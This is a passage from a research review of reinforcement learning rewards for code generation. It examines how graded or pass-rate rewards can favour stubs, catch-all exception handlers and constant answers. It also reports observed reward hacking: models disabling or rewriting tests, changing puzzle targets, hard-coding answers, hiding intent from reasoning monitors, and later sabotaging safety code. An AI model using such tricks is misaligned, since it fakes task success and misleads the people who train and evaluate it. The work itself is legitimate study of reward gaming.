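The early systems produced far more programs that compile, but their gains in correct programs were mostly small. None of the four teams tested an error-graded reward against a binary one. Later researchers compared pass-rate rewards with binary ones and got mixed results.

### More programs compile

Wang et al. and Shojaee et al. ran nearly the same test. They gave a model 5,000 Python functions with the last 25 tokens cut off, then measured how many of its completions compiled and how closely the new endings matched the originals. Edit similarity is higher when fewer single-character changes would turn one text into the other, and it is 100 when the two are identical. Exact match is the share of endings identical to the original.

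| System | Measure | Supervised training only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCoder | compiles | 46.84% | 94.48% |
| CompCoder | edit similarity | 64.47 | 64.53 |
| PPOCoder | compiles | 52.14% | 97.68% |
| PPOCoder | edit similarity | 68.54 | 69.22 |
| PPOCoder | exact match | 42.61% | 42.63% |

From the steady similarity, Wang and colleagues conclude that CompCoder doesn't sacrifice the fluency of its code, and Shojaee and colleagues conclude that PPOCoder didn't reach its compile rate by writing simple, arbitrary code. The figures support that much, because similarity would have fallen if the policy had drifted towards nearly empty endings.

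But similarity to the original functions hardly rose either. After PPOCoder's training, about 2,280 more of the 5,000 functions compiled, but the number of exact matches grew by only about one. Since all the original functions compile, every exact match does too, so the share of functions that compiled without matching the original rose from 9.5% to 55.1%. If the typical failed ending had lacked only a bracket, adding it would have produced an exact match, so most of the newly compiling endings must differ from the original in some other way. Some of them may still be correct, because different code can do the same job, but nobody ran them. Edit similarity can't show whether they are correct, since `a - b` differs from `a + b` by only one character but computes something else.

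Compiler feedback was only one cause of the higher compile rates. In CompCoder, reinforcement learning alone reached a compile rate of 76.48%, while training the discriminator and using it to choose among candidates reached 81.96% without reinforcement learning. Shojaee and colleagues removed compiler feedback from PPOCoder's reward in a test on translating Java to Python. The two scores for similarity to a reference program still raised the compile rate to 87.9%, compared with 92.1% for the complete reward and about 61% for the supervised model.

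### When compiling led to working code

Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether translated programs worked. They tested PPOCoder's translation models, which were trained without unit tests, on functions from TransCoder, a translation benchmark with unit tests. They first removed the roughly 30% of functions that overlapped with the training data.

| Outcome | Supervised model | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
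| correct | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| compile error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| runtime error | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| failed a test | 9.95% | 13.4% |
| timeout | 4.05% | 5.6% |

Compile errors fell by 29.9 percentage points and the share of correct programs rose by 24.4. This is the strongest evidence from the early systems that training a model to write programs that compile can also increase the number that are correct. Translation is a favourable case, though, because the source program already contains the algorithm, so a compile error may be the only thing wrong with the translation. Even in translation, the result varied by language pair. From Python to C++, compile errors fell by 26.4 points, but the share of correct programs rose by only 12.9 and the share that failed a test rose by 12.1.

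Writing a program from a description is harder, because the model has to find the algorithm too. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Shojaee and colleagues trained several versions of PPOCoder on APPS, where the compiler's signal is the four-level reward, and tested them on the simpler problems of MBPP:

| Reward | Compiles | pass@1 |
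|---|---|---|
| none (supervised model) | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| four levels | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| four levels and data-flow match | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| four levels and syntax match | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| all three | 96.5% | 26.1% |

The four levels alone brought a large gain. Compile rates and correctness mostly rose together. However, the version with the syntax score compiled more often than the one with the data-flow score but solved fewer problems. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to other factors, which they don't identify. A simple explanation is that the syntax score also rewards wrong code that resembles the reference.

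Le and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they moved a model from APPS to MBPP. With 80 attempts per problem, their supervised model solved 60.2%, and CodeRL raised this to 63.0%. Shojaee and colleagues may have started from a weaker model. The supervised model in their APPS comparison has the same 1.30% pass@1 as an older version that Le and colleagues had already improved on.

### A few more correct programs on APPS

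On APPS itself, the gains are small enough to count in individual problems. The test half of the dataset has 5,000 problems, and Le and colleagues measured pass@1 with one program per problem. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

| Training after the first supervised stage | pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00% | 100 |
| more supervised training | 1.50% | 75 |
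| the same, with the model's own samples treated as correct | 1.76% | 88 |
| reinforcement loss only | 1.64% | 82 |
| both losses (CodeRL) | 2.20% | 110 |
| CodeRL without the critic | 1.62% | 81 |
| CodeRL without the baseline | 1.36% | 68 |

CodeRL solved ten more problems than the model it started from. It solved fewer introductory problems (62 instead of 66), more interview-level problems (45 instead of 31), and the same number of the hardest problems (three). Chance could account for much of such a small difference in the total.

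The comparison with further supervised training looks better for CodeRL, which solved 110 problems against 75. Le and colleagues believe that more supervised training made the model fit the training solutions too closely, and that reinforcement learning avoids this. Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with the grades, because adding the model's own samples to the supervised training, as if all of them were correct, raised the count from 75 to 88.

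Removing the baseline hurt performance most, which Le and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalties for imperfect programs. Without the critic, CodeRL kept its four reward levels and its baseline but solved fewer problems than before reinforcement learning, so the error grades were not enough by themselves in this setting.

Better pretraining helped more than reinforcement learning. An earlier model of the same size solved 65 problems after supervised training. More Python code and a changed pretraining task raised that number to 100. CodeRL's best-known result, a pass@1 of 2.69%, also depends on refining and repairing programs after training.

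Liu and colleagues added RLTF's rewards one at a time:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised only | 1.30% | 3.39% | 17.80% |
| with coarse reward | 1.37% | 3.50% | 18.31% |
| with coarse and fine-grained rewards | 1.41% | 3.67% | 19.32% |
| with all three rewards | 1.45% | 3.78% | 19.92% |

Every step improves the results, but at pass@1 the whole series adds only about seven or eight problems out of 5,000, and the steps may be within the noise. In a separate experiment on the size of the fine-grained penalty, Liu and colleagues report a pass@1 of 1.31% with the penalty set to zero. If that run otherwise used the coarse reward alone, it should have matched the 1.37% in the table, and the gap is larger than either of the last two steps. The gain at pass@1000, about 106 problems, is easier to believe. A larger model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained more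 at pass@1, going from 1.64% to 2.04%.

Sampling programs from the current policy seems to have mattered about as much as the extra rewards. It gave 1.37% with the coarse reward alone, while programs collected in advance gave 1.34% with all three rewards together.

### Scores that did not reproduce

The published scores of the three systems are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues ran the public CodeRL model and measured a pass@1 of 1.30%, well below the 2.20% in Le and colleagues' ablations. They also measured a pass@5 of 3.32%, slightly above the published 3.10%, and note that other users had found the same pattern.

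How the programs were generated may explain much of this. For their ablations, Le and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable programs. Liu and colleagues sampled programs at random from the more probable continuations. A single random sample is more likely to fail, but five random samples differ more from each other than five beam search results, so at least one is more likely to succeed.

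Even so, CodeRL's reinforcement learning brought no visible benefit in the new measurement. CodeRL scored 1.30%, the same as Liu and colleagues' model with supervised training only, and its pass@5 was slightly lower than that model's 3.39%.

PPOCoder's code and models for APPS were not public, and Liu and colleagues never ran it. They estimated its pass@1 from the scores Shojaee and colleagues had reported, 1.74% for PPOCoder and 1.71% for CodeRL. They assumed that both were too high by the same proportion and reduced PPOCoder's to 1.32%. RLTF's 1.45% is above that estimate but below the reported 1.74%, so its lead over PPOCoder at pass@1 depends on the rescaling.

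All these models solved about 2% of the problems or fewer on the first attempt. At a success rate of 2%, eight independent attempts all fail 85% of the time, so a binary reward would have provided little training signal. Grading failures should help most under these conditions. The grades may have been essential to the gains, or most of the gains may have come from the supervised loss. Only a run with the same method and a binary reward could have shown which, and neither Le and colleagues' ablations nor Liu and colleagues' include one.

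### Where the failures went

Both teams also recorded how programs failed. Le and colleagues sampled 200 programs for each test problem. With CodeRL, more programs passed and fewer had compile errors or failed a test, but more crashed. Most of the remaining compile errors were syntax mistakes. Many crashes occurred while a program was reading its test input, for example because it expected a different number of values.

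Liu and colleagues compared about 20 programs per problem from the 2.7-billion-parameter model before and after RLTF training. After training, fewer programs ended in an error of any kind, and more ran to the end, where they either passed or gave a wrong answer. Syntax errors fell the most. Timeouts made up a slightly larger share of the remaining errors, which they attribute to programs that used to stop at a syntax error and now run for too long. They conclude that RLTF is better at removing compile and runtime errors than at correcting a program's logic.

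This pattern would appear if the policy learned to program in stages, from valid syntax to code that runs to correct code, but it would also appear if the policy gamed the reward. Suppose a program crashes because it misreads its input. The policy might learn to read the input properly but still get the calculation wrong, or it might learn to ignore the input and print 0. Either change turns a crash into a failed test and raises the four-level reward by 0.3.

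The share of correct programs rose in both systems, so gaming can't explain all of the results. But the rise was small, and it doesn't show what happened to the much larger number of programs that still failed.

### Binary and pass-rate rewards since 2025

Later language models solve programming problems much more often, so binary rewards less often fail to distinguish between attempts. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its reasoning models, also tested partial credit directly. Mistral's standard recipe used a binary reward for code, and many samples were wasted because all the attempts at a problem had the same score. Mistral therefore trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed.

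The proportional reward made training faster and cut the discarded data to about a third. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. *AMDKernelVault* reports that partial credit provides more usable training signal, but the additional signal did not produce a better model here.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two rewards more broadly, with several base models and two training algorithms. The pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training. By the end, a single attempt was slightly more likely to succeed than with the binary reward (higher pass@1), but several attempts together solved fewer problems (lower pass@k for larger k). The successes must therefore have been concentrated on fewer problems.

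The same paper compares which training tasks the model solved under each reward, counting a task as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. For a model with seven billion parameters, the outcome differed on only 97 tasks. The pass-rate reward therefore did not systematically do what partial credit is supposed to do, which is help the model solve tasks that it left unsolved under the binary reward.

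With partial credit, Mistral's model did slightly worse on single attempts, and the models in the 2026 comparison did slightly better. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and trained them for different lengths of time. In both studies, partial credit made early training more efficient but didn't clearly improve the final model.

Binary rewards remain common. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes pass-or-fail results as the reward that GRPO and its variants use for code. It criticises this reward as too sparse and looks for reliable ways to reward partial success, so the question is still open.

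These comparisons provide little evidence about the lower levels of CodeRL's scale, because a plain pass-rate reward gives 0 both to a program that doesn't parse and to one that runs but fails every test. Ye and colleagues did use the four compiler outcomes as one of the whole-program rewards they compared with their line-by-line scores. They report a pass rate 5.1% higher with line scores than with whole-program rewards. But their test set had only 100 problems, and they concede that a direct comparison is difficult because the reward models were trained on different data. The result also doesn't show whether the four outcomes are better than a binary reward.

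Some researchers still grade errors in steps. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The paper bases these levels on an analysis of failed programs, many of which crashed or printed nothing. A program that prints a wrong answer on every test thus gets 60% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest, compared with 35% on CodeRL's scale.

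## What can a model gain under such a reward without solving the task?

Every error-graded scale described so far rewards a wrong answer more than a compile error, even if the program makes no attempt at the problem. The one-line program `print(0)` runs and fails its tests, so on CodeRL's scale it earns −0.3, the same as a long program with a single mistake in its logic. The published scales are enough to calculate when such a stub earns more than a real attempt. These calculations show what a reward encourages, but not that any model behaved that way.

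### When a stub beats an honest attempt

Suppose that on a particular problem, an honest attempt passes every test with probability p, crashes with probability r and fails to compile with probability c. Otherwise it runs and gives a wrong answer. On the scale of Le and colleagues, its expected reward is

p × 1.0 − r × 0.6 − c × 1.0 − (1 − p − r − c) × 0.3 = −0.3 + 1.3p − 0.3r − 0.7c

A stub that always runs and always fails its tests earns −0.3. The honest attempt therefore pays better only if

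1.3p > 0.3r + 0.7c

With r = 0.20 and c = 0.10, the right side is 0.13, so p must exceed 0.10 for an honest attempt to earn more than the stub on average. The early models passed about 2% of the APPS problems. At p = 0.02 and the same error rates, an honest attempt earns about −0.40 on average, 0.10 less than the stub. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the comparison, because it shifts both rewards by the same amount.

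Under a binary reward, an honest attempt earns more on average than a stub whenever p is above zero, because a stub gets the same reward as any other failure. The incentive to write stubs comes entirely from the lower grades, which are meant to help with hard problems.

The condition depends on the success rate for each problem, so a good average doesn't remove the incentive. A model that always solves half of its problems and almost never solves the rest has an average success rate of about 50%, but on the second half a stub still earns a higher average reward if honest attempts sometimes crash. Because the model reads the problem first, it could in principle learn to write stubs only for problems that look hard. Le and colleagues' starting model solved a far smaller share of the competition problems than of the introductory ones. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning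 for Code Generation*, a newer model with seven billion parameters, trained with a binary reward, failed all 16 attempts on 172 of 403 test problems. It may be able to solve some of these, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would still fail 16 times in a row 19% of the time.

Better models also write fewer programs that crash or don't compile, which lowers the threshold. If 5% crash and 1% don't compile, p only has to exceed 0.017. If half don't compile, p must exceed 0.27 even if none crash. Shojaee and colleagues' supervised model was roughly in the second situation on MBPP, but training with the four levels still raised its share of correct programs.

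Even when the reward favors a stub, the policy may not learn to produce one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy samples, and a model pretrained on human-written code probably seldom answers a problem with `print(0)`. The calculation also leaves out the KL penalty and the supervised loss on human-written solutions, both of which pull the policy away from stubs. PPOCoder's matching scores also discourage stubs, because a stub shares almost nothing with the reference program. With the error rates from the first example, an honest attempt beats the stub even at p = 0 if the sum of its two matching scores is, on average, more than 0.13 above the stub's.

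### Catching every exception

A policy can also avoid the penalty for crashing without fixing the fault. In Python, code inside a `try` block that runs into an error passes control to the `except` block instead of stopping the program. Here is the crashing addition program with such a handler:

```python
try:
    a = int(input())
    b = input()
    print(a + b)
except Exception:
    print(0)
```

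For the inputs 2 and 3, the program prints 0. It still can't add, but its reward rises from −0.6 to −0.3. Under the rewards of Liu and colleagues, it also avoids the penalty for the faulty line, which adds another 0.3 when averaged over all tokens. The staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, as large an increase as going from passing no tests to passing all of them. Gorinski and colleagues' reward doesn't change, because it scores crashes and wrong answers the same.

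A policy that writes a stub gives up any chance of solving the problem, but it can add a handler to a real attempt and keep that chance. On the four-level scale, the handler raises the expected reward by 0.3r regardless of p, so the incentive remains even on problems the policy usually solves and disappears only when its programs no longer crash. With r = 0.20, the gain is 0.06, about as much as raising the success rate by 4.6 percentage points.

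Handlers can't catch a missing bracket, because a program with one never starts. They have legitimate uses, such as reading input until it runs out, so a handler in a program isn't proof of gaming.

### Answers that are sometimes right

Pass-rate rewards add another way to gain. Suppose a problem asks whether a number has some property, and the correct answer is YES in half of the tests. The program `print("YES")` then passes half of them, and RLTF's adaptive reward gives it

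−0.3 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.35

An honest attempt gets a higher reward than the constant answer only if it passes more than half of the tests on average. A model that solves the whole problem 30% of the time and otherwise passes no tests would get a higher average reward by giving the constant answer. RLTF's coarse reward weakens this incentive because it still scores the constant answer as a failure, at −0.3.

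The next table compares the scales by converting each reward to a percentage, with 0% for the lowest reward on the scale and 100% for a correct program. The last column gives the success rate above which trying to solve the task earns more on average than submitting `print(0)`, assuming that 20% of attempts crash, 10% don't compile and failed attempts pass no tests. The RLTF row leaves out the line penalty and assumes a coarse reward of −1.0 for compile errors.

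| Reward | Crashes on every test | `print(0)`, no test passed | Constant answer, half the tests passed | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary | 0% | 0% | 0% | above 0% |
| CodeRL | 20% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| RLTF, coarse and adaptive | 12% | 21% | 41% | 5% |
| Gorinski and colleagues | 17% | 17% | 76% | 2% |
| *SecureCodeRL*, functional part | 20% | 60% | 80% | 35% |

Each scale has a different weakness. Gorinski and colleagues' reward gives little to a stub that never returns a right answer, but its square root makes the first passed tests the most valuable, so a constant answer is well rewarded. CodeRL's reward gives no credit for passing only some of the tests, which prevents constant answers from gaining but also leaves real progress unrewarded.

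Programs that do attempt the problem can also get a high pass rate without coming close to a solution. *Beyond Binary* gives a made-up example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones has a pass rate of 82%, while one that passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones has a pass rate of 50%. Even if each hard test counts about 4.5 times as much as an easy one, the first program still scores higher, because there are so many more easy tests.

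Real collections of tests are often just as lopsided. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one before training. A program that passes only the easy tests on such a problem gets at least 0.87 from RLTF's adaptive reward.

### How group normalisation enlarges small gains

A difference of 0.3 between a crash and a caught exception looks small next to the 1.3 for a correct program. GRPO can erase this proportion, because it does more than subtract the group average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average:

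advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

CodeRL and RLTF didn't use GRPO, but anyone who combined their scale with it would get this division too. Suppose that five of eight sampled programs crash, and the other three catch the exception and print 0. The average reward is −0.4875, so the three lie 0.1875 above it. The standard deviation is about 0.145, which gives each of the three an advantage of about +1.29. Three correct programs among eight get exactly the same advantage under a binary reward:

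| Group of eight | Advantage before dividing | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| five crash, three catch the exception (four levels) | +0.19 for the three | +1.29 for the three |
| five fail, three are correct (binary) | +0.63 for the three | +1.29 for the three |
| all eight fail (binary) | 0 | 0 |

When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. If k of G samples have the higher reward, each of them gets an advantage of √((G − k) / k), whether the gap is 0.3 or 1.3. This formula follows *Dr. MAS* (2026) in averaging the squared deviations over all samples to compute the standard deviation. Dividing instead by one fewer than the number of samples, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, gives +1.21 in both cases. With that second convention, *NGRPO* (2025) calculates an advantage of 2.47 for a single correct program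 among eight, and a single caught exception alongside seven crashes would get the same advantage.

With pass-rate rewards, the enlargement can be even greater. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that for groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the division stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. When rewards rise in small steps, the division can enlarge a single step by a factor as large as the number of steps. For example, if a coding problem has 100 tests, seven programs might pass none while the eighth passes one by printing a constant. The eighth then gets the same advantage as a single correct program would under a binary reward. One of the paper's training runs with fractional rewards and this division broke down, but another run, with a different model and a control on output length, trained normally. The paper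 presents the calculation as a worst case.

The division can also change which outputs the update favours. An example in *GradAlign* (2026) uses groups of two, where the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose a policy is equally likely to crash, give a wrong answer or be correct, and each outcome receives CodeRL's reward. Without the division, training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, because its reward of −0.3 is below the average. With the division, a wrong answer gains as much when paired with a crash as it loses when paired with a correct program, so on average the update no longer directly discourages wrong answers.

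Some algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation, including RLOO, which uses the average of the other samples as its baseline. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares RLOO with GRPO and reports that the early lead of the pass-rate reward was smaller with RLOO. The paper suggests that GRPO had enlarged the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones were scarce. In *Beyond Binary*, the model solved 40.4% of Codeforces problems with a fixed divisor and 38.1% with the standard deviation. But according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

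### What one correct program changes

A correct program still gets the highest reward on all of these scales. Suppose the group of eight now has four crashes, three caught exceptions and one correct program. After the division, the correct program gets +2.54, the crashes −0.62 and the caught exceptions −0.02. A single success is enough to remove the reinforcement for catching the exception, though catching it still scores better than crashing.

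The distortion therefore matters most when the policy rarely finds a correct program. At a success rate of 30%, 94% of groups of eight samples contain at least one correct program, but at 10% only 57% do. If the policy drifts so far towards stubs that all eight samples are stubs with the same reward, every advantage is zero. The policy can then recover only through another part of the training, such as the supervised loss, or through a chance success.

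Supporters of partial credit can reply that a binary reward gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, so even imperfect grades might help. *SecureCodeRL* makes this argument with a pilot on 20 problems, in which only the model trained with partial credit passed any tests, and only on one problem. That model had also gone through an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the extra training could explain the difference.

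*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* tested the reply more directly, on 392 problems for which no sampled program was fully correct. For each problem, the researchers took a correct solution from a stronger model, made one small update with the pass-rate reward, and measured whether that solution became more probable. On average, its probability hardly changed, because some samples raised it and others lowered it.

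In one of the paper's examples, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything into a single huge number and divided it by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it got a larger advantage than a program that passed fewer tests but was closer to a working method. To estimate how common such conflicts are, the researchers had a language model compare the failed programs with the correct solution. In 57% of the problems, a program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only small repairs had a negative advantage. With stricter instructions or a different judge model, the figure fell to as little as 21.5%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

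## Which gaming behaviours were observed in code training?

Tampering with the tests is the best-documented form of gaming in code training, and the clearest measurements of it come from training with a binary reward. The evidence from systems with rewards graded by compiler errors is weaker. Wang and colleagues write that models trained with reinforcement learning exploit the fact that blank output compiles, but they don't report how often this happens. Le and colleagues only warn that a model might hard-code answers.

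Reports of gaming differ in how much they prove, depending on where the behaviour appeared. If it appeared in ordinary training, the model and the reward were enough to produce it. Some researchers deliberately leave a loophole open, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did in *Countdown-Code*. This lets them measure gaming exactly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training offers such a loophole. A warning that a model could game the reward, without an observed case, shows only that someone thought it possible.

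| Behaviour | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| blank output | CompCoder | developers' statement, without counts |
| changing the problem | Countdown-Code | measured in an environment built to allow it |
| disabling the test | Countdown-Code | measured in an environment built to allow it |
| rewriting tests or grading scripts | coding environments at AI companies | reported from production training |
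| hard-coded answers | models trained on Countdown-Code, then given other tasks | measured after training, by a judge model |
| hard-coded answers | CodeRL on MBPP | warning only |
| deleted code, caught exceptions | CodeRL, PPOCoder | not reported |

### Blank output in CompCoder

When CompCoder had to write a whole function from a description, a blank file earned the full reward. Wang and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is "good at making use of this", and that the resulting code compiles but differs greatly from what the original model would write.

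The completion task had a similar loophole. Suppose the model receives this beginning of a function:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
```

The missing line is `return result`. Without it, the function computes the sum but doesn't return it, and Python can still parse the text. A blank ending or a comment therefore earns the same +1 as the correct line. This loophole exists only if the given part already compiles. If the text breaks off after `result +=`, the model has to write at least a valid expression.

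Wang and colleagues mention all this to explain why they added a KL penalty, not as an experimental result. They show no blank outputs and don't report how often the policy produced them. They seem to be describing something they saw in their own runs, but it could also be what they expected to happen.

They also set a minimum length of 96 tokens for whole functions and treated whitespace-only output as a failure, which suggests that they took the problem seriously. With these rules, the compile rate for whole functions rose from 70.3% to 96.2%, so blank files can't account for the gain. Other empty programs could still account for some of it, because a function with a long comment and no working code compiles and easily reaches 96 tokens.

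### Did PPOCoder learn to write short, easy programs?

Shojaee and colleagues similarly considered whether PPOCoder's compile rates rose because it wrote short programs that compile easily. In the completion task, the steady edit similarity was evidence against this. For translation between programming languages, they used CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines word overlap with matches in syntax and data flow. After training, the compile rate was higher for 29 of the 30 language pairs and CodeBLEU for 20.

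This is good evidence against stubs, because a nearly empty translation would have little in common with the reference program. It is weaker evidence that the translations were good, because PPOCoder's training directly rewarded matches in syntax and data flow, which are part of the score.

The results for a few language pairs look suspicious. From Python to C, the compile rate rose from 70.81% to 95.80% while CodeBLEU fell from 56.83 to 52.15, as one would expect if the policy had moved to simpler code. But the test set for this pair contained only 24 programs, so the increase represents only about six more programs that compiled.

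Shojaee and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the policy from writing short, easy code. They trained a version without the penalty to translate Java to Python, using only the compiler's signal as a reward. Its compile rate was clearly lower than with the penalty. If the policy had learned to write empty programs, nearly all of them should have compiled, so this kind of gaming probably doesn't explain the lower rate.

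### Deleted code and caught exceptions

A policy can also catch the exception or delete the line that fails, so that the program gives a wrong answer instead of crashing and earns a higher reward. Neither Le and colleagues nor Shojaee and colleagues report a policy that learned to do this, but their analyses would probably have missed it.

In an appendix, Le and colleagues sort CodeRL's compile errors and crashes by type. The most common crashes involved list positions that don't exist, invalid values and wrong data types. A program that catches its own exception appears in neither count because it produces no error. It belongs with the programs that ran and failed a test, which the appendix doesn't examine.

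The overall shares of each outcome are more useful. If CodeRL had taught the policy to delete failing lines, catch exceptions or write stubs, fewer programs should have crashed and more should have failed tests. The opposite happened, so probably none of these tricks became common. This argument doesn't extend to RLTF, where fewer programs ended in an error after training.

Shojaee and colleagues print three examples of PPOCoder's output, and all show real repairs. In a translation from PHP to Python, the supervised model used a variable before giving it a value and replaced PHP's largest integer with half of `n`. PPOCoder's version compiled. In a translation from Java to C++, the supervised model used a data type that doesn't exist, and PPOCoder used the correct one. The third example is an APPS problem for which both models' programs compiled, but the supervised model's program failed some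 hidden tests.

Three selected examples can't show what the typical program looked like. The large rise in correct translations on TransCoder is better evidence, because a program missing an essential part would normally fail its tests.

In one of the TransCoder results, the share of Python-to-Java translations that timed out rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. Shojaee and colleagues attribute timeouts mostly to infinite loops. Code with an infinite loop can compile, and the reward was calculated without running the programs, so training did nothing to discourage such loops. But the loops don't raise the reward either, so they are an unpenalised fault rather than a case of gaming.

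### Tampering with the tests in Countdown-Code

In the early systems, the policy wrote a program and the training procedure ran the tests, so the policy had no test file to edit. Newer coding models often work as agents in a folder that contains both the program and its tests, and they can change either. Khalifa and colleagues built a minimal version of this setup around Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

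The model receives two Python files. The first, `solution.py`, contains the puzzle and a blank for the answer. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
numbers = [3, 5, 7]
target = 22
expr = None
```

The second file, `test.py`, checks whether the expression reaches the target and uses every number exactly once. The intended solution is to set `expr` to `"3 * 5 + 7"`. But the model can change the target to 15 and answer `"3 + 5 + 7"`, or rewrite the check to always return True.

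Apart from a basic reward for correct formatting, the reward is binary and depends on whether the test passes, so error grades can't be the cause of any gaming here. Khalifa and colleagues also score each answer against the original puzzle, but the policy never receives this score during training. They count an output as gamed if it passes the editable test but doesn't solve the original puzzle.

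Of eight models first trained directly with GRPO on 4,000 puzzles, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the test had a loophole and using it was rewarded.

The results changed when the models first learned from a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally disabled the check without being told to. These outputs also passed the test, so they stayed in the data and made up about 1.2% of it, or fewer than 200 examples.

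After this supervised training, the models almost never gamed the test, but most began to within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates of 80 to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

To check the cause, Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the gamed examples. The model then hardly ever gamed the test, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately. The few gamed examples had therefore caused the gaming, at least in this model.

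They also varied the share of gamed examples in a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, using three models with about three billion parameters each. When 5% of the solutions were gamed, Llama-3.2-3B eventually gamed the test about 80% of the time, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B about 19%. At 10 or 20%, the two Qwen models gamed it about 45 to 52% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B reached its high rate sooner.

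In this set, a 5% share of gamed examples is only 100 examples. The larger set contained more, yet the same Llama model stayed below 20% there. The share of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differed in how many honest solutions the model saw.

### Two ways to cheat at the same puzzle

Khalifa and colleagues examined the methods of two models in more detail:

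| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| supervised training on o4-mini's solutions | no | yes |
| outputs gamed, always choosing the most probable token | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| outputs gamed, sampling at random | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| usual method | changes the target | disables the test |

The smaller model found its own method, which was to write an expression it could compute and then change the target to match the result. It never modified the test file. The larger model disabled the check in almost every gamed output, as o4-mini had sometimes done.

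Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular method as well as a general tendency to cheat. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

Some models started cheating after they stopped improving at the puzzles. Others had already learned to produce correct solutions but abandoned them to cheat. Both happened because disabling the test every time gives a higher average reward than solving the puzzles honestly, unless the model can solve all of them. A model that honestly solves 70% of the puzzles gets an average reward of 0.7, which rises to 1.0 if it always disables the test.

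Disabling a test earns as much reward as writing a correct solution, so finding more correct solutions doesn't discourage it. A stub, by contrast, earns less than a correct solution under the four-level reward. Replacing an error-graded reward with a binary one wouldn't remove the incentive to disable tests.

Countdown-Code covers only a narrow range of gaming. The model has a single turn and can see both files, and its changes are easy to detect. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that this form of cheating would be impossible if the tests were hidden, and that their environment doesn't capture gaming that a model spreads over many steps or conceals in its reasoning.

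### Reports from production training

The cases closest to ordinary training come from AI companies. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues studied OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks in which it could edit both the program and the tests. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, the model first gamed the tasks openly by rewriting grading scripts and overriding the functions that checked its work. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it still gamed them at high rates but no longer revealed the intention in its written reasoning.

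MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that had learned to game coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code. They cite both studies as evidence that test tampering also occurs in production training.

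These cases show that test tampering also happens outside toy puzzles, but the summaries give no exact rates and don't link the behaviour to a reward for less serious errors. As in Countdown-Code, the models were able to tamper because they had access to the tests.

Other researchers have built larger environments for the same purpose. Wong and colleagues (2025) compared countermeasures on LeetCode-style programming problems whose tests the models could overwrite. Zhong and colleagues (2025) created ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that a model can pass only by gaming. On realistic versions of these tasks, leading models cheated in up to 76% of cases. ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it doesn't identify which part of their training caused the behaviour.

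### Hard-coded answers

A model doesn't have to edit a test if it can read the expected answer. Each problem in MBPP comes with three tests, and Le and colleagues, following earlier work, included them in the prompt. For an addition task, the model might see that `add(2, 3)` must return 5 and write:

```python
def add(a, b):
    if a == 2 and b == 3:
        return 5
```

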